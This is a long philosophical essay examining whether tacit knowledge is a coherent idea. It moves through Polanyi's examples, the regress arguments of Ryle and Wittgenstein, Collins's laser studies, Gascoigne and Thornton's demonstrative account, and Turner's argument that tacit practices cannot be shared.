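# Is tacit knowledge a coherent idea? Philosophical criticisms and reformulations

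## Polanyi's claim and the regress arguments behind it

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that someone has and uses but does not, or cannot, put into words. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, popularised the idea and summarised it in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) as "we can know more than we can tell". People now apply the term to abilities as different as recognising a face, touch typing, diagnosing a patient at a glance and understanding a language. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether the idea is coherent, because it is not obvious that something nobody can state counts as knowledge.

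Two of Polanyi's examples recur. In a passage of *Personal Knowledge* (1958) that Thornton (2020) quotes in *Tacit knowledge second stab*, Polanyi says that he can ride a bicycle and pick out his macintosh (his raincoat) among twenty others, though he cannot say clearly how he does either. He insists that he still knows how to do both. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi (1966) adds that a cyclist may have no idea how he keeps his balance, or an entirely wrong idea, and still ride happily. According to physics, a rider who tilts by an angle *a* must steer into a curve on the side of the tilt, and the radius of the curve should be proportional to *v*²/*a*, where *v* is the speed, so doubling the speed at the same tilt quadruples the radius. Few cyclists have heard of this rule, and a beginner who memorized it would still fall off.

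To explain such cases, Polanyi distinguishes two kinds of awareness, which he introduces in *Sense-Giving and Sense-Reading* (1967) with the example of a pointing finger. When someone points at an object, we see the finger, but we use it to find the object rather than examining it. Polanyi calls our awareness of the object focal and our awareness of the finger subsidiary. Similarly, the cyclist relies on many small muscular movements to attend to the ride, and someone who spots a friend in a crowd relies on features of the face to attend to the friend.

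The two kinds of awareness interfere with each other. Polanyi (1962) notes in *Tacit Knowing* that if someone repeats the word "table" twenty times while attending to the movements of their lips and tongue, the word loses its meaning. Similarly, a pianist who concentrates on his fingers can bring his playing to a halt. But subsidiary awareness need not be unconscious. Polanyi's skier is intensely aware of controlling every part of his body, yet could not state the principles by which he stays upright.

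Polanyi applies this to all knowledge, not just skills. A person who has memorized a driving manual can't use it until they work out which lever each sentence refers to and what it feels like to do what the sentence prescribes. He concludes that all knowledge is "either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge". Marjorie Grene, the philosopher who helped him with *Personal Knowledge* and became his leading interpreter, also takes him to mean that every act of knowing has a subsidiary root. Meek (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge*, a review of Neil Gascoigne and Tim Thornton's book of the same name, uses Grene's reading to correct the common mistake of treating explicit and tacit knowledge as two separate stocks. On this reading, "tacit" describes how people hold and use whatever they know, including what they can recite.

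To generalise from the finger example, Polanyi needs it to be true that we always recognise a thing by way of other features, and that those features escape our focal attention. Thornton doubts both claims. There may be no informative answer to how someone recognises a patch of colour, except facts about optics and nerves that the perceiver does not know. And a man who recognises his coat by the way the sleeve hangs from the shoulder may be looking straight at both, and lack only a tailor's vocabulary to describe what he sees. These objections matter because they separate what a person overlooks from what a person cannot say, which Polanyi conflates.

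### Tacit, and knowledge

Any account of tacit knowledge has to show both that what it describes is tacit and that it is knowledge, and meeting one condition makes it harder to meet the other. The more fully a philosopher describes what a cyclist knows, the less tacit it looks, but without that description there is less reason to think that the cyclist knows anything, rather than just having a body that works.

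Chick-sexing is a favourite example in this literature. Thornton reports that after four to six weeks of training a sorter might sex 200 day-old chicks in 25 minutes with 95% accuracy, and that experienced sorters reach 1,000 to 1,400 an hour at 98%. Such accuracy is too high to be luck. According to a history of the trade that Thornton cites, sorters often learned with the help of diagrams that they later stopped needing, though some writers have implied that they had no idea how they did it. This history makes the skill easier to understand, but it also makes chick-sexing a weaker example of tacit knowledge.

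Polanyi's own writings, however, apply "tacit" broadly. He includes "neural traces in the brain" among the things that a perceiver tacitly knows. Walter Gulick, a sympathetic scholar whom Thornton quotes, lists nine sorts of thing that Polanyi's "tacit" covers, from the automatic workings of the body through moods, goals and background beliefs to grammar. Much of this is certainly unspoken, but it is hard to see why a nerve signal should count as something the person knows.

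Gascoigne and Thornton sort the possible positions with three principles. Gascoigne and Thornton (2013), in *Second natures*, a chapter of their book, set them out as follows:

- PC, the principle of codifiability: "All knowledge can be fully articulated, or codified, in context-independent terms."
- PA, the principle of articulacy: people can articulate everything they know, provided they may use context-dependent terms as well as context-independent ones.
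- PI: "There can be knowledge that cannot be articulated."

Context-independent terms are general words or symbols that a reader can understand without seeing a particular case, such as those in the formula for the bicycle. Context-dependent terms include demonstratives, such as "this shade" or "that way", whose content depends on what the speaker is pointing out. PC entails PA, but one can accept PA and reject PC. For example, perhaps a painter can convey exactly which colour she wants, but only by holding up a sample and saying "this". PI contradicts both PC and PA.

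An older distinction, which cuts across this one, separates the strong claim that some knowledge cannot in principle be put into words from the weak claim that some knowledge simply has not been. Yu's essay *Tacit Knowledge*, on a group of Scandinavian philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein, traces the distinction to Harald Grimen and Kjell Johannessen. Grimen considers it a weak claim that a performer cannot describe his technique in mid-performance without spoiling it, because the performer or an onlooker could describe it afterwards. He says the same of the claim that nobody can spell out everything he knows at once. The strong claim requires a logical gap between knowing and saying. Even then, Grimen does not accept PI, because he holds that people can articulate in action what they cannot articulate in words.

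Grimen doubts that Polanyi made the strong claim, but Malik (2021), in *Tacit Knowing*, follows the educational researcher Georg Hans Neuweg in saying that he did. There is evidence for both readings. Polanyi grants that motion studies can identify some of the movements in a skill, and replies only that we knew how to make those movements before anyone described them, which is the weak claim. The experiments he cites also support only the weak claim. In one, Richard Lazarus and Robert McCleary flashed nonsense syllables at people and gave them an electric shock after certain syllables. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting the shock at the right syllables, yet could not identify those syllables. Polanyi took this as confirmation that we acquire knowledge we cannot tell, but he also admits that people can readily observe such cues once someone has identified them. On the other hand,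 he calls a wholly explicit knowledge "unthinkable", and if he is right, no number of motion studies could produce it. To support the strong claim, he needs an argument about what words can do, and the two best-known arguments of that kind come from Gilbert Ryle and Ludwig Wittgenstein.

### Ryle's regress

Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, attacks the view, which he thought most philosophers shared, that an action is intelligent only because the agent also performs an inner act of considering some proposition about how to act. He replies that knowing how to do something is different from knowing that something is the case, and cannot be built up from it. He imagines a good chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all and recites them on demand, but goes on playing stupidly. He fails to think of the right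 maxim at the right moment, or cannot see how to apply it.

One could try to repair this by giving the opponent further maxims about when to apply the first ones. Ryle's main argument is that the repair never ends:

1. Suppose that an action is intelligent only if the agent has first intelligently considered a proposition about how to act.
2. Considering a proposition is itself something that people do, and they can do it intelligently or stupidly.
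3. So, by the supposition, the agent must first have intelligently considered another proposition, about how to consider the first.
4. The same goes for that act of considering, and for the one before it, without end.
5. So nobody could ever begin to act intelligently.
6. People do act intelligently, so the supposition is false.

Ryle compares deriving intelligence from propositions to borrowing money, which would be impossible if no one had any. He argues that the agent must have some intelligence that is not borrowed from a proposition, and he locates it in the action itself. He makes the same argument about reasoning, using a case adapted from Lewis Carroll. A pupil understands an argument's premises and conclusion but does not see that the conclusion follows. His teacher adds the premise that if the original premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this but still does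 not see that the conclusion follows. Adding a further premise, that the previous one licenses the conclusion, does not help him either.

The argument depends on treating the consultation of a proposition as an act, something a person can do well or badly. Someone who holds that a skilled person simply has the relevant propositional knowledge, and draws on it without any separate act of considering, can reject step 1 as a description of his view. (Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson attacked Ryle's argument in 2001, and the dispute continues.)

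Even if Ryle's regress argument succeeds, it does not establish the strong claim. It shows at most that reciting truths is not what makes a performance intelligent. Ryle says that it is always possible in principle to state why a skilled person tends to succeed, and he cites Mrs Beeton's recipes and Aristotle's logic as cases where somebody did, though his remark that experts "can only show what they know" sounds like Polanyi. He also scorns the suggestion that an untaught reasoner knows the logicians' formulae "implicitly". He calls this a shuffle, because it only hides the propositions, and a fool might have hidden propositions too. So a defender of tacit knowledge who borrows Ryle's regress cannot describe tacit knowledge as a store of unspoken truths.

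Thornton uses the example of a macintosh to show that there is also a gap in the other direction. If recognising a macintosh is a skill that a person exercises directly, then someone who looks at the coat and says "macintosh" has apparently put his knowledge into words, and it is unclear why we should suppose that anything remains untold.

### Wittgenstein's pupil

A classroom scene in Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) seems to provide an answer. A teacher has trained a pupil to write out number series when given orders of the form "+ *n*", and has tested him on numbers up to 1000. By every ordinary standard, the pupil has understood. When the teacher asks him to continue the "+ 2" series beyond 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012.

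The teacher protests that the pupil should have added two and tells him to look at how he began. The pupil looks, and says that he did go on in the same way. Given the teacher's explanations, he naturally takes the order as we would take an instruction to add 2 until the series reaches 1000, then 4 until it reaches 2000, with the step growing by 2 at each further thousand. Everything he wrote before 1000 fits both interpretations, so the teacher cannot refute him by going over the old examples. Wittgenstein compares him to a person who responds to a pointing hand by looking from the fingertip back towards the wrist. This raises a difficulty for Polanyi's example of the pointing finger, because a finger directs our attention to an object only if we already take it in the usual way.

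The natural response is that the teacher should have been more explicit. He meant that the pupil should always write the next number but one. Wittgenstein's reply, in §186, is that this sentence is no better off than "+ 2", because what follows from it at any given stage is exactly what teacher and pupil disagree about. He generalises the point in §198 and §201. By an "interpretation" he means the substitution of one expression of a rule for another, and with that in hand the regress of interpretations runs:

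1. A person can take any expression of a rule, whether in words, symbols or examples, in more than one way.
2. Suppose that, to follow a rule, a person always needs an interpretation that settles which way to take it.
3. The interpretation is one more expression of the rule, so by step 1 a person can take it, too, in more than one way.
4. By step 2 it then needs an interpretation of its own, and so on without end.
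5. So interpretations alone never settle what the rule requires.

Wittgenstein says that each interpretation "hangs in the air together with what it interprets". The problem extends well beyond arithmetic. If using a word correctly means following a rule for its use, then a person who says "macintosh" is in the same position as the pupil, and so is anyone who reads a signpost. And if only interpretations connected a rule to its applications, any action would agree with the rule on some interpretation and conflict with it on another, and it would make no sense to speak of following the rule correctly.

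Yet nearly everyone who learns "+ 2" writes 1002 after 1000, without hesitating and without having discussed that step. Readers disagree about what Wittgenstein wanted to conclude from this, but they very commonly infer that something the teacher did not say must have fixed the correct continuation, since the words and examples did not fix it and pupil and teacher still know what it is. On this reasoning, the teacher could not have said it either, because anything he added would have been another expression open to another reading, and the strong claim follows.

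Polanyi reasons in a similar way about teaching the meaning of a word by pointing at instances. He says the learner has to bridge a gap by an intelligent effort, and a learner who succeeds has discovered something the teacher could not tell him. The sociologist Harry Collins infers the existence of tacit knowledge directly from Wittgenstein's regress in *Changing Order* (1985), a book about how scientists replicate one another's experiments. Since we all know the correct way to go on, he writes, "there must be something more to a rule than its specifiability". His example is the sequence "2, 4, 6, 8", which a member of the right society knows to continue sometimes with "10, 12, 14, 16" and sometimes with "who do we appreciate?". A stranger lacks whatever enables the member to choose between them, which Collins calls tacit knowledge.

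## What the rule-following argument shows, and Gascoigne and Thornton's account

In *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, Thornton (2013) describes how Collins argues for tacit knowledge by ruling out other explanations of how we know that "2, 4, 6, 8" continues with "10, 12, 14, 16". The instruction to go on in the same way does not settle the answer, because many continuations are the same in some respect. Telling people to keep adding 2 does not settle it either, since someone could add a 2 to the end of the last number and write 82, 822, 8222. Collins concludes that nobody can fully specify a rule, except by limiting the permitted answers in advance. On his view, tacit knowledge fills the gap between what a teacher says and what a successful pupil grasps.

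Collins had laboratories in mind as well as number series. In the 1970s he visited six of the seven British laboratories that were trying to build a TEA laser, a new type of gas laser already working in American laboratories. No one succeeded using written sources alone. Everyone who built a working copy had also learned something crucial from personal contact, and even a scientist who already had one working laser found it surprisingly hard to build a second. We would expect this if explanations always fall short and something unspoken supplies what they leave out.

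### Three difficulties for the gap

Thornton accepts that Wittgenstein's argument is related to tacit knowledge, but he does not accept that tacit knowledge fills a gap. He raises three difficulties in *Wittgenstein's regress argument and tacit knowledge* (2011).

One problem concerns what the pupil is supposed to know. If no words or examples fix the rule, but there is still a correct way to continue, then the complete series seems to exist independently of anything people say or do, like rails "invisibly laid to infinity". Tacit knowledge would be the pupil's access to these rails. But Wittgenstein brings up the rails to attack that picture, so his argument gives little support to anyone who relies on it. I doubt this objection applies to Collins, who thinks that what counts as "the same" is relative to a community and so doesn't need the rails.

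Thornton also argues that the pupil would have to guess, because an explanation that leaves infinitely many rules open gives him no reason to choose one over the others. If he chose the rule the teacher meant, it would be by luck. A defender could answer that a trained pupil doesn't choose a rule, and that a reliable tendency to continue correctly is enough for knowledge, whether or not he can justify how he continues. But a tendency is reliable only by some standard of correctness, and the defender still has to explain what sets that standard.

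Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) asks what makes it true that a person has always meant addition by "plus". She might have meant "quus", a function that gives the same answers as addition when both numbers are below 57, and gives 5 otherwise. If she has never added numbers that large, her past answers fit both functions. Any rule she recites can be read both ways, and her dispositions show only what she will say, not what she ought to say. Kripke's sceptic concludes that no fact about her settles which function she meant. We say that she means addition as long as her answers agree with everyone else's.

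According to Thornton, anyone who fills the gap with something tacit faces the same problem. If they describe it, the description is another expression that people can take in two ways. If they can't describe it, it may well be tacit, but they have lost their grounds for calling it knowledge, because it is unclear why we should think there is anything for the pupil to know.

The inductance of the laser's top lead turned out to matter, and scientists who copied existing designs made the lead short enough without knowing why. Collins offers this as an example of people not knowing how much they know. Thornton replies that no one seems to have known anything about the lead. The scientists made it short because they were copying a laser with a short lead, and they would presumably have copied a long one just as faithfully.

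### McDowell's reading

John McDowell, on whom Gascoigne and Thornton rely heavily, denies that there is a gap. The regress depends on the supposition that a rule always needs an interpretation. Collins keeps a version of this, since he thinks that the words always need supplementing, though by something other than words. McDowell takes the regress to refute the supposition. He cites §201 of the *Investigations*, where Wittgenstein concludes that "there is a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation", and that people exhibit it when they follow the rule or go against it in actual cases. People who share the practice of using signposts see which way a signpost points without first seeing a board on a pole and then working out what it means.

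Two later passages support McDowell. In §210 an imagined objector complains that a teacher who gives examples leaves the pupil to guess the essential thing. Wittgenstein answers, "Every explanation which I can give myself I give to him too." This may be encouraging, because the pupil is in as good a position as the teacher, or discouraging, because the teacher has nothing better than the examples either. In both cases the teacher is not holding back anything for the pupil to guess. In §213 Wittgenstein adds that although a doubt about how to continue was possible in certain circumstances, it does not follow that anyone did doubt, or even could. Explanations sometimes fail, but then the pupil can ask and the teacher can answer.

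This seems clearly a better reading of Wittgenstein than Collins's, which is close to the objector's view in §210. That is awkward for Collins, who in *Refining the Tacit* (2013) describes the later Wittgenstein as a dominant role model for his work. It is less clear how much the better reading changes. People who share the practice evidently have something that the deviant pupil lacks, and Collins could say that this is all he meant by tacit knowledge.

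Thornton agrees that something tacit remains, and he finds it in two places. The first is our shared reactions: what we find natural, what strikes us as similar, what we notice. The philosopher Stanley Cavell calls these a "whirl of organism". Without them, nobody could learn a rule with endless applications from a finite set of examples. We can describe any of these reactions to one another, a few at a time, but we cannot explain them all to someone who has none of them, because he would need them to understand the explanation. Unlike the weak claim, this sets a limit in principle, but the limit is on whom we can tell rather than on what we can say. It is also doubtful whether the reactions are knowledge, since a person who looks from wrist to fingertip when someone points does not seem to know something that a cat doesn't.

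The second place is the particular case. Wittgenstein observes in §179 that thinking of the right formula is not enough for a pupil to know how to go on, unless there is a connection between thinking of it and actually continuing the series. Another pupil may have nothing in mind, say "Now I know how to go on", and go on correctly. So even when a rule can be stated in general terms, a person who understands it must be able to recognise that this number comes next. It is natural to call this knowledge, since the pupil can get it right or wrong. Gascoigne and Thornton build their account on cases of this sort.

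### "That shade" and "that way"

Gascoigne and Thornton reject PC and PI and accept PA, which says that people can articulate everything they know, but some of it only with the help of the context. On their account, tacit knowledge is practical knowledge that is conceptually structured and context-dependent. They call it conceptually structured because it involves general concepts, and so has a content that a person can get right or wrong and give as a reason. They call it context-dependent because the person can express it only with demonstratives, in the presence of what it concerns.

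Gascoigne and Thornton take one model from McDowell's *Mind and World* (1994). We can see far more shades of colour than we can name, which has led some philosophers to think that experience is more fine-grained than our concepts. McDowell replies that a person looking at a shade can say "that shade" and so express a concept exactly as fine-grained as what she sees, provided she can still recognise the shade for at least a short time afterwards. The phrase specifies the shade completely, but only when the sample is there to refer to.

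The other model comes from Stanley and Williamson's attack on Ryle. Suppose that Hannah cannot ride a bicycle. Susan points to John, who is cycling past, and tells her, "That is a way for you to ride a bicycle." If it is, Hannah now knows that that way is a way for her to ride, which is knowledge of a proposition. Stanley and Williamson argue that knowing how is always knowledge of this kind. Bzdak (2008), in *On Amnesia and Knowing-How*, quotes their analysis, according to which "Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle" is true in a context if and only if there is some contextually relevant way *w* such that:

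- Hannah knows that *w* is a way for her to ride a bicycle, and
- she entertains this proposition under a "practical mode of presentation".

The second condition is needed because the first is too easy to meet. Hannah meets it as soon as Susan points, but she still can't ride. Rusu (2025), in *Practical Modes of Presentation*, calls this the sufficiency problem, and notes that a person can know that kicking the ball a certain way is a way to score without knowing how to score. A mode of presentation is a way of thinking of something, as when one person thinks of Venus as the morning star and another as the evening star. Presumably a cyclist thinks of *w* in a practical way and a spectator does not. But this comes close to naming the difference between them without explaining it, and Stephen Schiffer challenged the notion of a practical mode of presentation in 2002.

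Gascoigne and Thornton adopt the demonstrative but not the whole analysis. In *Wittgenstein's regress argument and personal knowledge* (2013), another chapter of their book, they concede that practical knowledge has a content, which a practitioner can articulate "from within". But like Ryle, they tie know-how closely to ability. "Irina knows how to add" normally implies that she can add. On their view, Susan's remark gives Hannah only a spectator's knowledge. Articulating practical knowledge requires a demonstration by a skilled person and a learner with "eyes to see" its point.

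### The béchamel sauce

In *Tacit knowledge second stab*, Thornton compares two cooks making a béchamel sauce. One follows a recipe, measuring the ingredients and cooking them at a set heat for a set time. The other works by eye. He fries roughly equal amounts of butter and flour until they look right, then adds milk a little at a time, stirring continually. After each addition the sauce thins almost to the consistency of the milk and then stiffens again, and the stiffening gradually takes longer. If he adds too much milk, the sauce will never thicken. He therefore has to judge when the stiffening has slowed enough that one last addition of milk and the heat left in the pan will give the right consistency by the time he serves it.

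This cook has concepts of dilution, heating and thickening, and knows how they are related. But when he applies them he thinks in terms of "that degree of stiffness" and "that quantity of additional milk", and he needs a pan of sauce to show someone else what he means. According to Thornton, his knowledge is tacit because he cannot put it into general terms that make sense away from the stove. It is still knowledge because he is applying general concepts to a particular case, and can do so correctly or incorrectly.

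Thornton would say that the recipe codifies the process, which is different from what the second cook knows. That would be his reply to the objection that the recipe already puts the cook's knowledge into general terms. He makes the same distinction about typing in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*. A skilled typist, a beginner who searches for each key and a machine may all do the same task. On one natural description, the skilled typist knows tacitly where the keys are, the beginner knows it explicitly and the machine knows nothing. Facts about the machine do not make the typist's knowledge any less tacit.

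This reply depends on counting pieces of knowledge by how a person thinks of things, not only by what the knowledge is about. Suppose a food scientist measures the viscosity of the sauce when the cook says "that stiff". On Thornton's way of counting, she knows something different from the cook, even though both are describing the same property of the sauce. Someone who counts only by what the knowledge is about will say that she has codified the cook's knowledge. In that case, the example supports only the weak claim that this cook has not put his knowledge into general words.

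PA also faces a challenge from the other side. In *Adrian Moore on ineffable knowledge* (2011), Thornton discusses the philosopher A. W. Moore, who accepts that a cook can use demonstratives to express how to make an omelette, but denies that anyone can do the same for their grasp of a concept such as green. If I hold up a leaf and say "This is what it is for an object to be green", it is hard to see what "this" refers to. It isn't the leaf, and Moore thinks only a Platonist could believe there is something else there to point at. He concludes that our grasp of the concept is knowledge we cannot express, which PI allows.

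Moore's reason is that nothing could show that we have the wrong concept of green, whereas a cook can discover that she is wrong about omelettes from what happens when she heats the eggs. Thornton grants this but points out that someone who has the concept can still apply it rightly or wrongly. Her knowledge is of the pattern of correct use, which a teacher can convey with examples to a learner who reacts as we do. I think this is a good answer if McDowell is right about rules. If he is wrong, pointing at leaves does not settle how the learner should apply "green" to new cases, just as the teacher's examples did not settle how Wittgenstein's pupil should continue the series. PA then fails for the concepts on which all other articulation depends.

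### Objections from Meek and Turner

Meek thinks that Gascoigne and Thornton accept the ideal they set out to challenge, because they treat explicit knowledge as the standard and admit tacit knowledge only after showing that it meets that standard. On her reading, Polanyi held that explicit knowledge would not be knowledge if it were cut off from any subsidiary root. A statement that nobody relies on is like a hammer lying on a table instead of in a carpenter's grip. Polanyi also put little weight on whether people can articulate what they rely on. Meek illustrates this with driving, since she can drive someone to the airport while talking philosophy and could teach that person to drive on another day.

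This is a fair correction about Polanyi. Thornton openly prefers to separate tacit knowledge from the distinction between focal and subsidiary awareness, which Meek regards as the core of the theory. But the two are closer than she suggests, since Thornton also holds that explicit knowledge always rests on tacit knowledge. They disagree about whether relying on something is enough for knowing it. Polanyi was willing to count neural traces among the things we tacitly know, which is a good reason to require more than reliance, even if articulacy turns out to be too demanding a test.

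The social theorist Stephen Turner is harsher. His *Tacit Knowledge Meets Analytic Kantianism* (2014) calls the book "more a redefinition of terms than an account of tacit knowledge". He points out that John needs no beliefs about ways in order to cycle past Hannah, and could be a chimpanzee as far as the example goes. When Susan points, Hannah learns to recognise a way of riding but does not acquire the skill, which is what people had always meant by tacit knowledge. Gascoigne and Thornton say that we can articulate all that we know, but Turner thinks they can say so only because they have left the skill out of the "all". They also never explain what a "way" is, beyond something we can recognise when someone points it out. They acknowledge that their account may "render largely irrelevant most of Polanyi's empirical examples", which Turner considers a serious drawback.

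They could reply that Turner is asking what produces the skill, whereas they are asking what makes it knowledge. For example, a full explanation of the laser builders' success would include the short top lead, but the lead was not among the things the builders knew about. So even a complete explanation of a performance does not by itself show whether the performer had knowledge.

Turner rejects this division of labour. When a baseball fielder practises throwing to first base, each throw hits or misses and the feedback improves the habit, so the habit is already accountable to the world in a plain factual sense. Chuck Knoblauch, a second baseman, lost the ability to make this throw when he thought about what he was doing. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took this as evidence that expert action involves no concepts, while McDowell replied that when Knoblauch threw well he was realising a concept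 of a thing to do. Turner sees no empirical difference between a habitual throw and a conceptual one, and concludes that McDowell has told us only how he uses the word "concept".

That seems too strong. A fielder who has the concept can usually do observable things that a creature with only the habit cannot, such as tell a bad throw from an unlucky one, correct a beginner, or show someone the grip and say "like this". But if these abilities make the difference, Gascoigne and Thornton's account suits some skills much better than others. It fits the cook's judgement well, because he goes by things he can see and point to in the pan, but it fits Polanyi's best-known example, the cyclist, badly. The cyclist steers into each tilt without noticing, and when he says "like this" and rides off, he shows a beginner very little of what keeps him upright.

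Turner also complains that Gascoigne and Thornton appeal to practices without facing the problems with the notion. When the cook says "that stiff", he relies on his pupil to see the same thing in the sauce that he does and to recognize it again in the next pan. Gascoigne and Thornton take it for granted that people who share a practice agree in this way, but Turner had argued twenty years earlier that nobody is entitled to assume it.

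## Stephen Turner's argument that tacit knowledge cannot be shared

Many theorists besides Gascoigne and Thornton assume that people who share a practice have something tacit in common. Historians of science say that researchers share a paradigm, political theorists say that citizens share a tradition, and anthropologists say that villagers share a culture. In *The Social Theory of Practices*, Turner (1994) treats these terms as one family, together with "ideology", "presupposition" and "tacit knowledge". In each case the theorist explains what people do by appealing to something hidden that the whole group shares. Turner began the book as a contribution to the theory of tradition, and ended up arguing "for its dissolution, at least in its standard forms".

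The family has two main branches. In one, the hidden thing is like an unstated premise. For example, people quarrelling over who should inherit a throne may all presuppose that only a legitimate child can. Nobody mentions this, but an outsider could write it down and work out what follows. In the other, the hidden thing is an embodied skill or disposition. Turner's example in *Practice Then and Now* (2007) is a good judge's "judicial sense", which we can point to but cannot usefully describe as a set of rules. Polanyi's tacit knowledge and Thomas Kuhn's paradigms belong to both branches, because a scientist relies on skills and presuppositions together. Turner's argument applies to both branches because it concerns how people could come to have the same hidden thing.

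### The argument from transmission

People who believe in shared practices usually argue that people communicate, which they could not do without a shared framework, so they must share one. Turner calls this a transcendental argument, meaning that it starts from a fact and infers what must be true for that fact to be possible. It resembles the argument that explicit rules always need something tacit to supplement them. But even if each of us needs something tacit to talk or do science, it doesn't follow that we all have the same thing.

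His objection runs roughly as follows:

1. To share a framework is to have the same framework.
2. Nothing tacit passes directly from one mind to another, so each newcomer has to acquire the framework from what he or she can see and hear.
3. Newcomers see and hear only other people's outward behaviour, and teachers can correct only the newcomers' outward behaviour.
4. Different tacit possessions can produce the same outward behaviour.
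5. So neither example nor correction can ensure that newcomers acquire the same tacit possession as their teachers, or as each other.

Here is an illustration, which is not Turner's. Two pupils learn to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8. Anna adds two each time. Ben has noticed that the last digits repeat in the order 2, 4, 6, 8, 0, so he writes them in that order and raises the number in front by one whenever he reaches 0. Both write 10, 12, 14, 16, and their answers will always match. If their teacher concludes that they have grasped the same tacit rule, she is wrong, and she cannot discover the mistake from their answers.

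The teacher could find out by asking Anna and Ben to go on in the same way from 7. Anna writes 9, 11, 13, while Ben is stuck. The teacher can then help Ben, but she will again be correcting only his answers, and he may again find his own way of getting them right. More varied tests rule out more differences in how the two get their answers, but they never rule out all of them.

Collins faces the same difficulty when he infers tacit knowledge from Wittgenstein's regress. The pupil has to learn any tacit rule from the same few examples and corrections, which fit many tacit rules just as they fit many explicit ones. Turner finds this problem of transmission in theories from Émile Durkheim's sociology to Kripke's version of Wittgenstein.

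The argument shows only that nothing guarantees that people have the same tacit knowledge. They might still have it by chance or because they learn in similar ways. Turner drew a stronger conclusion in 1994, writing that appeals to practice as a hidden collective object are "appeals to nothing" (quoted in Gulick, *Prolegomena to a Polanyian Theory of Practice*). That conclusion needs the further premise that our only evidence for the hidden object is the behaviour it is supposed to explain. This would not prove that the object doesn't exist, but it would remove the reason for believing in it.

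None of this rules out tacit knowledge in individuals. Anna and Ben each know how to continue the series, whether or not they can say how. Turner places Polanyi, Ryle and the political philosopher Michael Oakeshott among those who give the tacit a large role without treating it as a collective object. Collins does treat some tacit knowledge as collective, and in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013) Turner argues that Collins confuses the collective with the social. Perhaps a person can learn when to answer "who do we appreciate?" only by mixing with other people. That would make the knowledge social, but it wouldn't show that the group has it rather than each of its members.

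### Habits in place of practices

Turner uses habituation to explain why people behave so much alike if they do not share a hidden framework. Each person acquires habits through training and experience, and these habits only have to work well enough in dealings with other people. *Throwing out the Tacit Rule Book* (Turner, 2001) describes how children learn that 2 + 2 = 4. Some count on their fingers, some learn to sing the numbers, and some memorise a great deal and connect it up later. One child may fear humiliation at the blackboard, and another may be proud of getting the answer right. Almost all of them learn to add, and their answers do not show how they learned.

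In the same essay, which he reprinted in *Brains/Practices/Relativism* (2002), Turner draws on a dispute in cognitive science. Because people speak grammatically, many researchers had concluded that they must apply internal versions of grammatical rules. Connectionists offered a different explanation. They built networks that learned various tasks by adjusting their connections in response to examples and feedback, without anyone giving them the rules. A network's connections depend on its training history, so two networks can acquire the same ability with different connections. Turner thinks the same is probably true of people.

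He discusses one result that complicates the analogy. Smolensky, Legendre and Miyata showed in 1993 that a network that maximises a mathematical quantity they called Harmony could come to behave almost as though it contained certain grammatical rules. If learners who start in different places tend towards a common end point, they might acquire much the same grammar after all. Turner replies that more than one end point might be equally harmonious, and that real speakers of a language do vary. This is reasonable, but it makes sameness between learners an empirical matter, since learning might converge closely for grammar and hardly at all for table manners.

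Turner's account of habituation also reverses the usual explanation of ritual. On the traditional view, people perform rituals together because they already share a framework. He thinks that performing the rituals produces similar habits, and that the similarity is "literally superficial". The members of a congregation, for example, say the same prayer, but it affects each of them differently.

The most awkward case for Turner comes from the anthropologist Marcel Mauss, who observed that women in Paris began to walk in an American way after American films arrived there following the First World War. Nobody trained or corrected them, so feedback can't explain the change. In *Tacitness in Practice Theory*, a chapter of *Understanding the Tacit* (2014), Turner suggests that mirror neurons might explain it, since these nerve cells fire both when we make a movement and when we see someone else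 make it.

He denies that this would rescue the idea of shared practices, because people can copy only what they see, and what they copy depends on their own bodies and past training. Millions have watched Tiger Woods swing a golf club, and none has copied the swing exactly. Turner later accepted that mirror neurons may have no real importance for cognition. His argument does not depend on them, since any mechanism that works through what people can see and hear allows the same hidden differences.

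### Norms, objects and purposes

The philosophers Theodore Schatzki and Joseph Rouse reply that practices are not hidden causes. According to Schatzki, whose view Turner reports, a practice consists of things people do and say. These express but are not caused by certain understandings, rules, aims and emotions. The participants don't all need the same understanding, as long as their activities fit together, which Schatzki calls orchestration. For example, a buyer and a seller can take part in the same market while thinking about it differently.

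Rouse holds that practices are normative because they divide actions into correct and incorrect ones. In *Practice Theory*, Rouse (2007) describes a view common among practice theorists, that a practice is nothing more than its continuing performance, and that each performance makes sense only against the background of others. On such an account, Anna and Ben share a practice because the same corrections apply to both, whatever goes on in their heads. The practice exists in public, so nobody has to transmit a hidden copy of it.

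In *Explaining Normativity* (2007), Turner objects that Rouse escapes the problems of explanatory theories only by giving an uninformative account. In *Practice Relativism* (2007), he adds that we don't need to call practices normative to explain them. We can explain why Ben writes 10 by describing his habit and how his teacher has responded to it, and it is unclear what calling 10 correct adds to this explanation. Turner also suspects that Rouse has to place norms outside the world of causes. Rouse rejects that separation in *How Scientific Practices Matter*, where he argues that the normative and the material constitute each other.

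The dispute is partly about what needs explaining. Turner wants to know how Ben came to write 10, whereas Rouse wants to know what it is for 10 to be the right answer. In *Explaining Practices*, Ylikoski (2003) concludes that Turner's arguments succeed against the common explanatory uses of practices but leave many legitimate non-explanatory uses. This seems right, and it lets Schatzki and Rouse keep using the word "practice", but it is less help to sociologists who want practices to explain why people behave as they do.

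The sociologist of science Andrew Pickering locates the continuity of a practice in physical objects. Turner illustrates the idea with the American Indians who became skilled riders and built a new way of life around the horse. They may have acquired only the horse from Europeans and worked out the rest for themselves, including how to ride. If a practice is just people using certain objects together, there is no mental content to transmit.

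Turner finds this attractive but doubts that objects are enough. Polanyi had observed that scientific traditions are hard to transplant, even to places that have the equipment and some training. Laboratories still hire junior scientists from other laboratories for their hands-on experience with a technique. Many countries adopted constitutions on British or American lines but did not get the politics the drafters had hoped for. In each case people have to learn something that doesn't come with the object or the document, although they need not all learn exactly the same thing.

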